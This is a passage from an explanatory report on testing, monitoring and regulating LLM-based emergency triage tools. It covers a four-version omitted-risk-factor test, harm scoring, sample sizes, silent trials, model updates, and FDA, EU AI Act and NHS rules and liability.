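Until a simulator passes the last two checks, a good result on it shows only that a model has passed a preliminary test. The simulated users in the study by Bean and colleagues would have failed the last check, because results with them did not predict how well real people did. The simulated patient in the SAFE-Triage study that answered "no" to anything missing from the record would deny every withheld fact.

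Eight of the paper's 13 authors list the company Atman Labs among their affiliations, though the paper declares no conflict of interest. The paper argues for these requirements but does not test them on a model.

### One case in four versions

The test below applies the first two requirements to a single risk factor. It builds on published proposals, but nobody appears to have run it in this form. It also borrows from two studies. Srirag and colleagues deleted parts of triage interviews, and *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) tested triage models with missing data and with the patient's sex and race changed.

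In that study, LLMs were more robust than the other methods tested. Robustness is usually a strength, but a model has failed if it gives the same confident answer after a decisive fact is removed from the input, instead of flagging the gap and requesting the missing information.

The example is the 52-year-old smoker with chest pain, a normal ECG and a normal troponin. All four versions of his notes state that he has no diabetes, high blood pressure or other common risk factors, so only the question of artery disease is open. The tool can respond that he may go home or that he should stay for further assessment, or it can ask a question.

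| Version | What the notes add | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Present | He had a coronary stent placed five years ago | Stay, because his HEART score is 4 |
| Denied | He has never had a stent or any artery disease | Home, because his HEART score is 3 |
| Not mentioned | Nothing | Ask about stents and artery disease |
| Irrelevant | He had a knee operation five years ago | Ask about stents and artery disease |

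If the tool asks, the tester replies that the patient has a stent, and the tool should then recommend keeping him in hospital. This checks both whether the tool asks and whether it uses the answer.

The denied version identifies models that react to the word "stent" even when the man doesn't have one. Zhang found a similar fault with other details. The irrelevant version identifies models that give more cautious answers after any mention of surgery.

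The tester then makes three comparisons. The model's answer should differ between "present" and "denied" and between "denied" and "not mentioned", but should be the same for "not mentioned" and "irrelevant". The rate of wrong changes is the share of comparisons that don't give the expected result, including those where the answer should have changed but didn't.

Each version of the notes needs several runs, because a model can give different answers to identical notes. If the answer changes as often between runs of the same version as between versions, the stent may not have caused the change.

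### Scoring the answers by harm

Some wrong answers are much worse than others. A tester might, for example, give a tool 10 penalty points for sending home a man who has a stent, and 2 for keeping a man when he has denied having one or when the tool hasn't asked. In the "not mentioned" and "irrelevant" versions, the man does have a stent, but the tool doesn't know this and the tester does.

| Tool's habit | Present | Denied | Not mentioned | Irrelevant | Wrong changes | Harm points |
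|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone home | Home | Home | Home | Home | 2 of 3 | 30 |
| Keeps everyone | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay | 2 of 3 | 6 |
| Treats no mention as a denial | Stay | Home | Home | Home | 1 of 3 | 20 |
| Treats any operation as a danger | Stay | Home | Ask | Stay | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| Gives the safe response | Stay | Home | Ask | Ask | 0 of 3 | 0 |

A tool that sends everyone home and one that keeps everyone have the same rate of wrong changes, but different harm points. The points for needless stays are necessary because without them, a tool that keeps everyone would get a perfect score.

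The points describe how a tool fails but don't predict how much harm it would do in a department. In the earlier illustration, about 7.5% of chest pain patients whose notes don't mention a stent have one anyway. Among 1,000 men like this whose notes don't mention a stent, a tool that treats no mention as a denial would send home 75 who have one, for 750 points. A tool that keeps everyone would needlessly keep the other 925, for 1,850 points. This reverses the order of the two tools. A hospital choosing between them needs to know how common the missing fact is among its own patients, though a tool that asks about it would do better than either.

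The size of the penalties is also open to argument. The threshold formula offers a way to check them. With a 2% threshold, keeping one man who goes on to have a cardiac event does as much good as 49 needless stays do harm. The rough estimates of this man's risk were 2.8% with the stent and 1.7% without it:

benefit of keeping him with the stent = 0.028 × 49 − 0.972 = 0.40

cost of keeping him without it = 0.983 − 0.017 × 49 = 0.15

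A wrong discharge is therefore about 2.7 times as harmful as a needless stay, whereas the points are set at a ratio of five. His risk is close to the threshold either way, so neither mistake does much harm on average. If a hidden fact raised the risk to 20%, the ratio would be about 60. Clinicians should therefore set the penalties case by case and publish them before anyone runs the test, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a product.

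### How many cases are enough

One chest pain patient can reveal a fault but can't show that a tool is safe. Suppose a model's true miss rate is p. The chance that it gets through n separate cases without a miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model misses none of n must-not-miss cases in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing a miss rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 such cases with no misses, or about 15,000 visits if 2% of patients have a must-not-miss condition.

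One miss raises the requirement to about 475 cases, and two misses raise it to about 630. A good model may well need this many cases. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. Researchers should decide in advance how many cases they will use, because adding more after a disappointing result makes passing by chance more likely.

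The cases must also be separate patients. Writing four versions of each of 75 patients gives 300 prompts, but not 300 separate cases. If 300 separate cases are split equally among ten conditions, each condition has 30, so finding no misses is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10% for any one condition.

Testing how a model handles a single risk factor requires many more visits. Suppose that for a tenth of patients with a must-not-miss condition, the right decision depends on one fact in the history. Finding 300 of those patients would take about 150,000 visits. Written cases are less realistic, but they are the only practical way to test many such facts.

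A miss rate under 1% is also far lower than people achieve. Kaiser Permanente's nurses undertriaged 36.7% of patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses. If a tool reduced that to 20%, a trial with about 110 such patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital could reasonably adopt a tool that passes this easier test, provided nurses still check for facts it might miss.

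### From past records to silent trials

Past records can quickly supply thousands of visits for testing, as they did for Nedos and colleagues. But selecting records can exclude the patients who would expose an omission, as in two examples given by Sivanathan and colleagues.

Saenz and colleagues tested an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters where its confidence passed a set threshold. In the excluded encounters, the diagnoses matched 87.0% of the time. Deferring uncertain cases can be sensible, but a hospital needs both figures because it still has to care for those patients.

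Ferber and colleagues evaluated an AI agent on more than 500 emergency cases. They took the patients' histories from clinicians' discharge summaries and excluded cases with incomplete documentation. By the time a clinician writes a discharge summary, somebody has usually asked about stents and blood thinners. A test like this therefore provides little evidence of how well a tool would work before anyone has asked those questions.

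A silent trial avoids part of this problem because the model receives only the information available at the time, even if notes are half-finished or vital signs are missing. Staff can't see its output, so it can't mislead them. Researchers can later compare its triage levels with the nurses' levels and with what happened to the patients.

The design can help researchers study omissions. When the hidden tool generates a question about blood thinners, the triage staff don't see it, but a research nurse could ask the patient afterwards. The answers would show how often an unmentioned risk factor was present, which is the figure that reversed the ranking of the two tools above. Researchers would also need a rule for revealing the output if the tool detects a danger that the staff have missed.

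*ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* comes close to this design. Between January and April 2024, it compared the model with physicians on history-taking, diagnosis, tests and disposition for 32 consecutive adults, who all received their usual care. If 2% of patients have a must-not-miss condition, a group of 32 would probably include none of them, so the study could test whether the method was feasible but not whether the model was safe.

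Mount Sinai's study of admission predictions shows that a much larger comparison is possible. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that more than 500 nurses took part over two months. According to Epocrates, adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. Nurses' judgement could still be useful in triage, because the study covered only admission, and a nurse who catches one unusual patient in a thousand barely changes an average.

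### Trials in working departments

The most favourable evidence from live triage concerns a tool that isn't an LLM. Taylor and colleagues found better recognition of critical illness and faster patient flow after its introduction (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, the study that Xi summarises). Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes how the tool shows a recommendation on the nurse's screen.

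Xi gives the study an evidence rating of 2, or "good". Studies of a tool's introduction often don't assign patients at random, so other changes in a department can account for some of the improvement. Commercial ties are another reason for an independent repeat. Three co-authors of Taylor's study, including Levin and Steinhart, list Danaher Diagnostics as an affiliation in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates the economics of TriageGO.

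In a meta-analysis published in October 2026, Ashour and El-Banna combined four studies of AI triage in adults. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill above one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The combined AUC was 0.874, with a plausible range of 0.845 to 0.898. Results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.80 to 0.92.

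A model can have a good AUC and still consistently miss a dangerous risk factor. If a model with an AUC of 0.874 instead ranked 2% of critically ill patients as lower risk than every healthy patient, because it always ignored their blood thinners, its AUC would fall only to about 0.857, which is still within the plausible range for the average.

The AUC also doesn't reflect where a hospital draws the line between urgent and less urgent patients, which affects how many emergencies are missed. In Ashour and El-Banna's scenarios, AI triage might prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but add 45 to 120 false alarms, or roughly three or four for each miss prevented. They note that few of the studies reported how the models performed at specific thresholds.

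*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* is the only trial among the studies here of an LLM system in a working emergency department. Yesil gives its main results. The trial followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units, one with the system, called SHAKED, and one without.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs that experts judged appropriate | 99 of 100 sampled |
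| Adverse events detected | None |
| Length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units |
| Time for a specialist consultation | 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but possibly by chance |
| Clinicians' use of the tool | Fell from 68% to 30% |

One inappropriate output in 100 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%. The absence of adverse events offers limited reassurance because few patients were likely to have a must-not-miss condition. At a prevalence of 2%, about 23 of the 1,138 patients would have had one, and only some of those were in the unit with the tool. Even if all 23 had been there and the tool had missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%. The odds that a physician opened the tool also fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift, which further reduces the evidence, especially about tired physicians.

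The trial was an early-stage evaluation under *DECIDE-AI*, the IDEAL Collaboration guideline by Vasey. *DECIDE-AI* describes such studies as a bridge between development and clinical use, and a step towards large comparative trials. The trial is therefore not flawed for being small, but nobody should present it as proof of safety.

Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that SHAKED was in use at Rambam Health Care Campus and that, according to its developers, it had cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for consultations by 25 minutes. A comparison with a unit that didn't have the tool showed no clear gain in either. The developers' figures may cover a different period or other departments, but the comparison is better evidence.

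The registered Rambam study is probably part of the same project. Syfrah lists a target of 20,000 patients, with length of stay as the main outcome. If 2% of them had a must-not-miss condition, that would be about 400 people, which could be enough to estimate a miss rate if the researchers recorded misses. Length of stay is a poor substitute for a miss rate, because wrongly sending the man with the stent home would shorten his stay.

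### Monitoring after introduction

Once a tool is in use, a hospital can look for patients who went home and came back. A return within 72 hours that ends in admission may mean that someone missed the diagnosis, but usually it does not. *Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2026), an abstract from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine meeting, reports that 11.0% to 18.6% of the visits flagged by three standard rules of this kind involved a missed opportunity for diagnosis.

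The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4 read the records. Emergency physicians then judged random samples of the same visits, 357 in total, from ten emergency departments.

| Type of visit | Missed diagnoses the model flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Return and admission within 72 hours | 85.7% | 19.8% |
| Return to intensive care within 10 days | 100% | 27.8% |
| Transfer from a ward to intensive care | 55.6% | 26.3% |

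The figures imply that about 11% of the 72-hour returns involved a missed diagnosis. Physicians would have to read about 480 of every 1,000 such records, and they would find about 94 of the 110 missed diagnoses. This would usefully reduce their reading, but the same does not hold for transfers to intensive care, where the model overlooked almost half of the missed diagnoses. The 100% figure is also based on a small number of patients, because the 357 visits were spread over three groups.

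The team also combined the model with coded rules to search return visits within nine days for conditions where emergency care makes a difference. This system flagged 110 of 207 cases, and blinded reviews suggest that about 45% of its flags were correct. Staff rated the model's case summaries 4.1 out of 5 for giving feedback to individual clinicians, but only 1.4 for improving the wider system.

An LLM that checks records, like one that triages patients, can't account for a stent that nobody recorded. Return visits also exclude patients who went to a different hospital, died at home, or were undertriaged but never left the hospital. A hospital could find some of the last group by listing, as Sax and colleagues did, patients triaged at level 3 or below who went on to need a critical intervention.

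Reviewing the tool's own output can also reveal bad advice that happened to do no harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of this kind in Kenya. A triage department could do the same if it stored each prompt, the answer, the nurse's decision and the exact model version. Reviewers should check a sample of the answers against the patient's full medication list and older records, because a prompt that omits a risk factor doesn't show that anything is missing.

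### When the model changes

A supplier can replace the model in a product without changing the product's name, and the new version may handle blood thinners differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues faced this uncertainty when they tested ChatGPT Health.

Monitoring would be slow to reveal that an update had increased missed diagnoses. A department with 60,000 visits a year, 2% of them involving a must-not-miss condition, would see about 100 such cases a month. If an update raised the miss rate from 1% to 3%, monthly misses would rise from about one to about three. Even at the old rate, three or more misses would occur by chance in about 8% of months, so one such month would be weak evidence of a problem. After three months, nine misses instead of the expected three would be hard to attribute to chance, but by then six more patients would have been harmed or put at risk. These figures assume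 that the department finds every miss.

Before switching to a new model, it is safer to run the four-version test on both the old and new models and compare the results case by case as well as in total. Suppose the old model gives safe answers in 294 of 300 cases and the new one in 297. The new model has the better total, but it may have corrected all six old failures and introduced three new ones. If all three involve blood thinners, the hospital may need to fix the problem before accepting the update.

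The hospital should repeat the test after any change that affects the model's input, such as a new prompt, a different speech recogniser or a redesigned triage form. It should also keep some of the test cases private. If a supplier has seen them, or the model has trained on them, a perfect score may show only that the model has learned the answers.

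## Legal duties and responsibility for the decision

A tool that recommends a triage level is probably a medical device in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, so its maker has to meet device rules before selling it. Device status depends mainly on the maker's intended purpose, so the same LLM can power a regulated triage tool and an unregulated writing assistant. The nurse and the hospital have their own duties to the patient.

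### The four criteria in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has exempted decision support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, published on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains how the agency currently interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

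| Criterion | What the software must do | How a triage tool fares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Passes with notes and one set of vital signs, fails with an ECG waveform |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | Usually passes with symptoms, history and guidelines |
| 3 | Support a health professional with recommendations | Fails if it advises patients, and may fail if it gives a single answer |
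| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation | Probably fails if the decision is urgent |

Software that fails any one of these criteria is a device. Under Criterion 1, the FDA treats a clinician's written ECG report as medical information but the tracing itself as a pattern. Likewise, a single troponin result is medical information, but software that uses troponin readings over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack analyses a pattern. A tool for the man with chest pain might therefore meet the criterion when it uses only his first result, and fail it after an update that makes it track later ones.

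Triage fits Criterion 3 poorly because the ESI requires a single level, while the FDA expects exempt software to offer options rather than a specific output. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. A single triage level would therefore not be a problem by itself, but a tool that also fails Criterion 4 could not rely on this policy.

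Consumer tools fail Criterion 3 because their users are patients. The FDA handles some of them under other policies, and it may choose not to enforce device rules for those it considers low risk.

### When a decision is too urgent to review

The law does not mention urgency. The FDA added a limit for time-critical decisions, reasoning that a professional making one is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency's 2022 guidance placed this limit under Criterion 3. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the 2026 version considers it under Criterion 4 instead. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

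The FDA's examples help to show where the line falls. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results for a professional to review. It does intend to regulate software that:

- raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis
- identifies a possible heart attack from a written ECG report and blood results
- recommends a care pathway for acute back pain that may need immediate treatment
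- indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre

None of these is an ESI tool, but the first two decision points of the ESI concern much the same question, whether the patient needs care now. A tool that recommends an ESI level while the patient is at the desk is therefore probably a device.

Advice on disposition is harder to classify. At a town hall in March 2026, FDA staff said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail Criterion 4. They also said that software built on an LLM can meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. A physician with an hour to read the reasons for a recommended discharge has a better chance of reviewing them than a nurse with two minutes. An unsure maker can ask the agency for a formal determination.

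### Whether review can work when a fact is missing

Criterion 4 is based on the assumption that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. That assumption fails if nobody has asked the man with the nosebleed whether he takes blood thinners, because the stated basis for triage level 4 may then be accurate but incomplete.

The FDA partly anticipates this. It recommends that makers identify the required inputs and that the output show what is unknown about the patient, including missing values. It also treats failing to act because the software gave no prompt as a form of automation bias. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, includes an example of exempt kidney failure software that indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

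Software can flag a missing input only if its maker has specified that the input is expected. A tool that accepts any free text could therefore present a basis for its recommendation that looks complete but doesn't mention blood thinners. Even a list of required inputs would not reveal that a patient had wrongly denied taking them.

The FDA also wants professionals to understand how the software reached its recommendation. In another of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails Criterion 4 partly because users cannot see which variables most influenced the result. An LLM can easily write a list of influential facts, but Mayne and colleagues found that models are often wrong about what would change their own answers. A maker that relies on such a list would need to show that the list is correct.

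The agency may ask for usability testing, though it does not recommend a particular method. The most relevant test would check whether nurses notice a missing risk factor when working at the pace of real triage. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they would.

The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt from device rules include tools that write patient summaries. A tool that leaves the warfarin out of a summary could therefore be exempt even if the triage tool that uses the summary is regulated as a device. A hospital that checks only the triage tool would miss the cause of the error.

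### What the maker of a US device must show

A new device usually reaches the US market by one of three routes. A 510(k) clearance requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new types of devices with low or moderate risk, and the maker must show that general and special controls can make the device reasonably safe and effective. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most clinical evidence.

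None of these routes automatically requires a trial showing that patients do better. A hospital should therefore ask whether the FDA has authorised the product, what the maker tested, and whether the tests included cases with a missing risk factor.

Makers must also report certain injuries and malfunctions after sale. They can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future software changes, so that they do not need a new submission for each one. For an LLM, such a plan could require the maker to repeat the four-version stent test before every update.

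### Two routes to high risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk AI systems, and a triage tool can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The second is through Annex I, which lists product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. A tool qualifies this way if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside assessment.

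Most triage LLMs would qualify by both routes. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. All these classes require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

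| Kind of tool | Route | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Triage tool that device law does not send for outside assessment | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Device that needs outside assessment but has no use listed in Annex III, such as one that advises on ward treatment | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Triage tool that also needs outside assessment as a device | Both | Unclear, with 2 December 2027 the safer assumption |

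The third row probably covers most LLM triage products. The Omnibus requires their makers to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but the recital that explains the two dates does not address tools that qualify by both routes. These tools are still on the Annex III list, so a maker that waits until August 2028 risks being eight months late, though one could argue that the later date should apply because the device procedure does.

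White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the later date for AI embedded in medical devices and the earlier one for stand-alone systems. It does not settle which date applies to a stand-alone triage program that is itself a medical device.

Once the duties apply, makers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight. The Act also requires them to help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to competent staff and monitor the tool in use. The makers' duties also apply to those outside the EU that sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The postponement does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

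Duties under the AI Act may still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law protects patients well enough to limit some of these duties. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

A product already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying LLM could well count as a significant change, particularly if it alters how the tool handles risk factors, but that example is not in the Omnibus.

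### Clinical safety standards in the NHS

Two NHS standards apply to health software in England, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Both require two main documents and a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management.

The first document is a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient, and what the maker or hospital has done about it. The second is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe enough for a stated use. A hospital needs its own safety case because the maker can't know, for example, whether the hospital's record search will find an old cardiology letter.

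The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. It treats software as a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, and software that advises how urgently a patient needs care will normally qualify. Great Britain's classification of devices is still older than the EU's and puts much decision support in the lowest class, for which makers declare conformity without outside assessment. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

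Until those rules change, a device registration in Great Britain may be weak evidence that anyone independent has tested the tool, so the hospital's own safety case matters more.

### A hazard log entry for an omitted risk factor

The entry below is an illustration with invented rates. The department described earlier has 60,000 visits a year, of which about 1,200 involve a must-not-miss condition. If the right decision depends on one fact for a tenth of those patients, that makes 120 a year. If the model doesn't receive that fact for 39% of them, as in the earlier example of an old clot, there are about 47 omissions. If nurses notice half of these, about 23 patients a year get a decision that ignores the fact.

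| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool recommends a level without accounting for a decisive risk factor |
| Example | A man with a nosebleed takes warfarin, and the tool recommends level 4 |
| Causes | Nobody asks, a summary or search drops the answer, or the model gives it too little weight |
| Possible harm | Delayed treatment leading to permanent injury or death |
| Frequency before controls | About 23 patients a year |
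| Maker's controls | A required list for each complaint, rules in code, and no low-urgency level while an item is "not asked" |
| Hospital's controls | The nurse chooses a level first, and the tool can only raise it |
| Evidence | The four-version test, a silent trial, and audits against full medication lists |
| Frequency after controls | About 6 patients a year, if the model lacks the fact for only 10% |
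| Decision | Silent trial only, until the results support this estimate |
| Owner and review | Clinical safety officer, after any change to the model, prompt or triage form |

The log should compare these figures with the number of omissions expected without the tool. If nurses working alone would overlook the fact in 20% of the 120 patients, they would miss it in 24. The tool without controls, at 23 omissions, would therefore bring almost no improvement. Adding the controls would lower the figure to 6 and prevent about 18 omissions a year, but only if they work as well as assumed in the entry. Both figures also leave out cases where the model has the fact but gives it too little weight, so the true frequencies could be higher.

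The safety case then has to connect this entry to a specific claim, such as that, for adults who walk in with one of ten listed complaints, the tool does not cause nurses to miss more decisive risk factors than they would alone. A general claim that the tool is accurate is too vague to support. The four-version test and the silent trial support part of the specific claim, but only a study in which nurses see the output can show whether they become less alert. Without that evidence, the safety case should state the gap and limit the tool's use accordingly.

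### Who is liable for an omission

No reported court decision appears to settle who is liable when an LLM's triage advice leaves out a risk factor. Courts would have to start from existing rules on negligence and defective products, which vary by country and by US state.

Clinicians must generally give the care that a reasonable clinician would give in the same situation. Following or departing from a tool's advice does not by itself determine whether they met this standard. Professional bodies such as the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and the UK's Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) can influence the standard, because courts may treat their statements as evidence of accepted practice. These statements do not override medical device law or a hospital's own duties.

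A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as choosing an unsuitable tool or giving nurses no time to check the output. Federal law also requires US hospitals that participate in Medicare and have an emergency department to give everyone who comes for emergency care an appropriate medical screening examination. Triage does not normally satisfy that duty, so a hospital could not rely on an LLM's low triage level to turn away the man with the nosebleed.

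The maker may be liable if the product was defective or its warnings were inadequate, though US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product for this purpose. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker, but under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), 510(k) clearance generally does not.

A new EU directive on product liability explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and lets an injured person claim for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent.

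The table applies these general rules to the man with the nosebleed. It shows where a claim would probably focus, but not how a court would decide it.

| How the warfarin was lost | Clinician | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked, and the tool did not prompt | Should a reasonable nurse have asked? | Did it allow enough time to ask? | Should the tool have required the question? |
| The nurse recorded it, but the search missed it | Should the nurse have noticed the omission? | Did it test the search on its own records? | Did it warn that searches can miss medicines? |
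| The model had it and still recommended level 4 | Why did the nurse accept level 4? | Did it test the tool for this fault? | Was the tool defective? |
| The tool showed "not asked", and the nurse dismissed it | Why did the nurse dismiss it? | Had too many prompts made this likely? | Was the prompt clear and easy to use? |

More than one party could be liable in every row. The patient would also have to prove that the omission caused the harm, which is difficult if the bleeding would have been just as serious with faster treatment. The hospital's stored prompts and outputs could show which row applies. If the hospital kept only the final triage level, nobody may be able to tell whether the nurse, the search or the model left out the warfarin.
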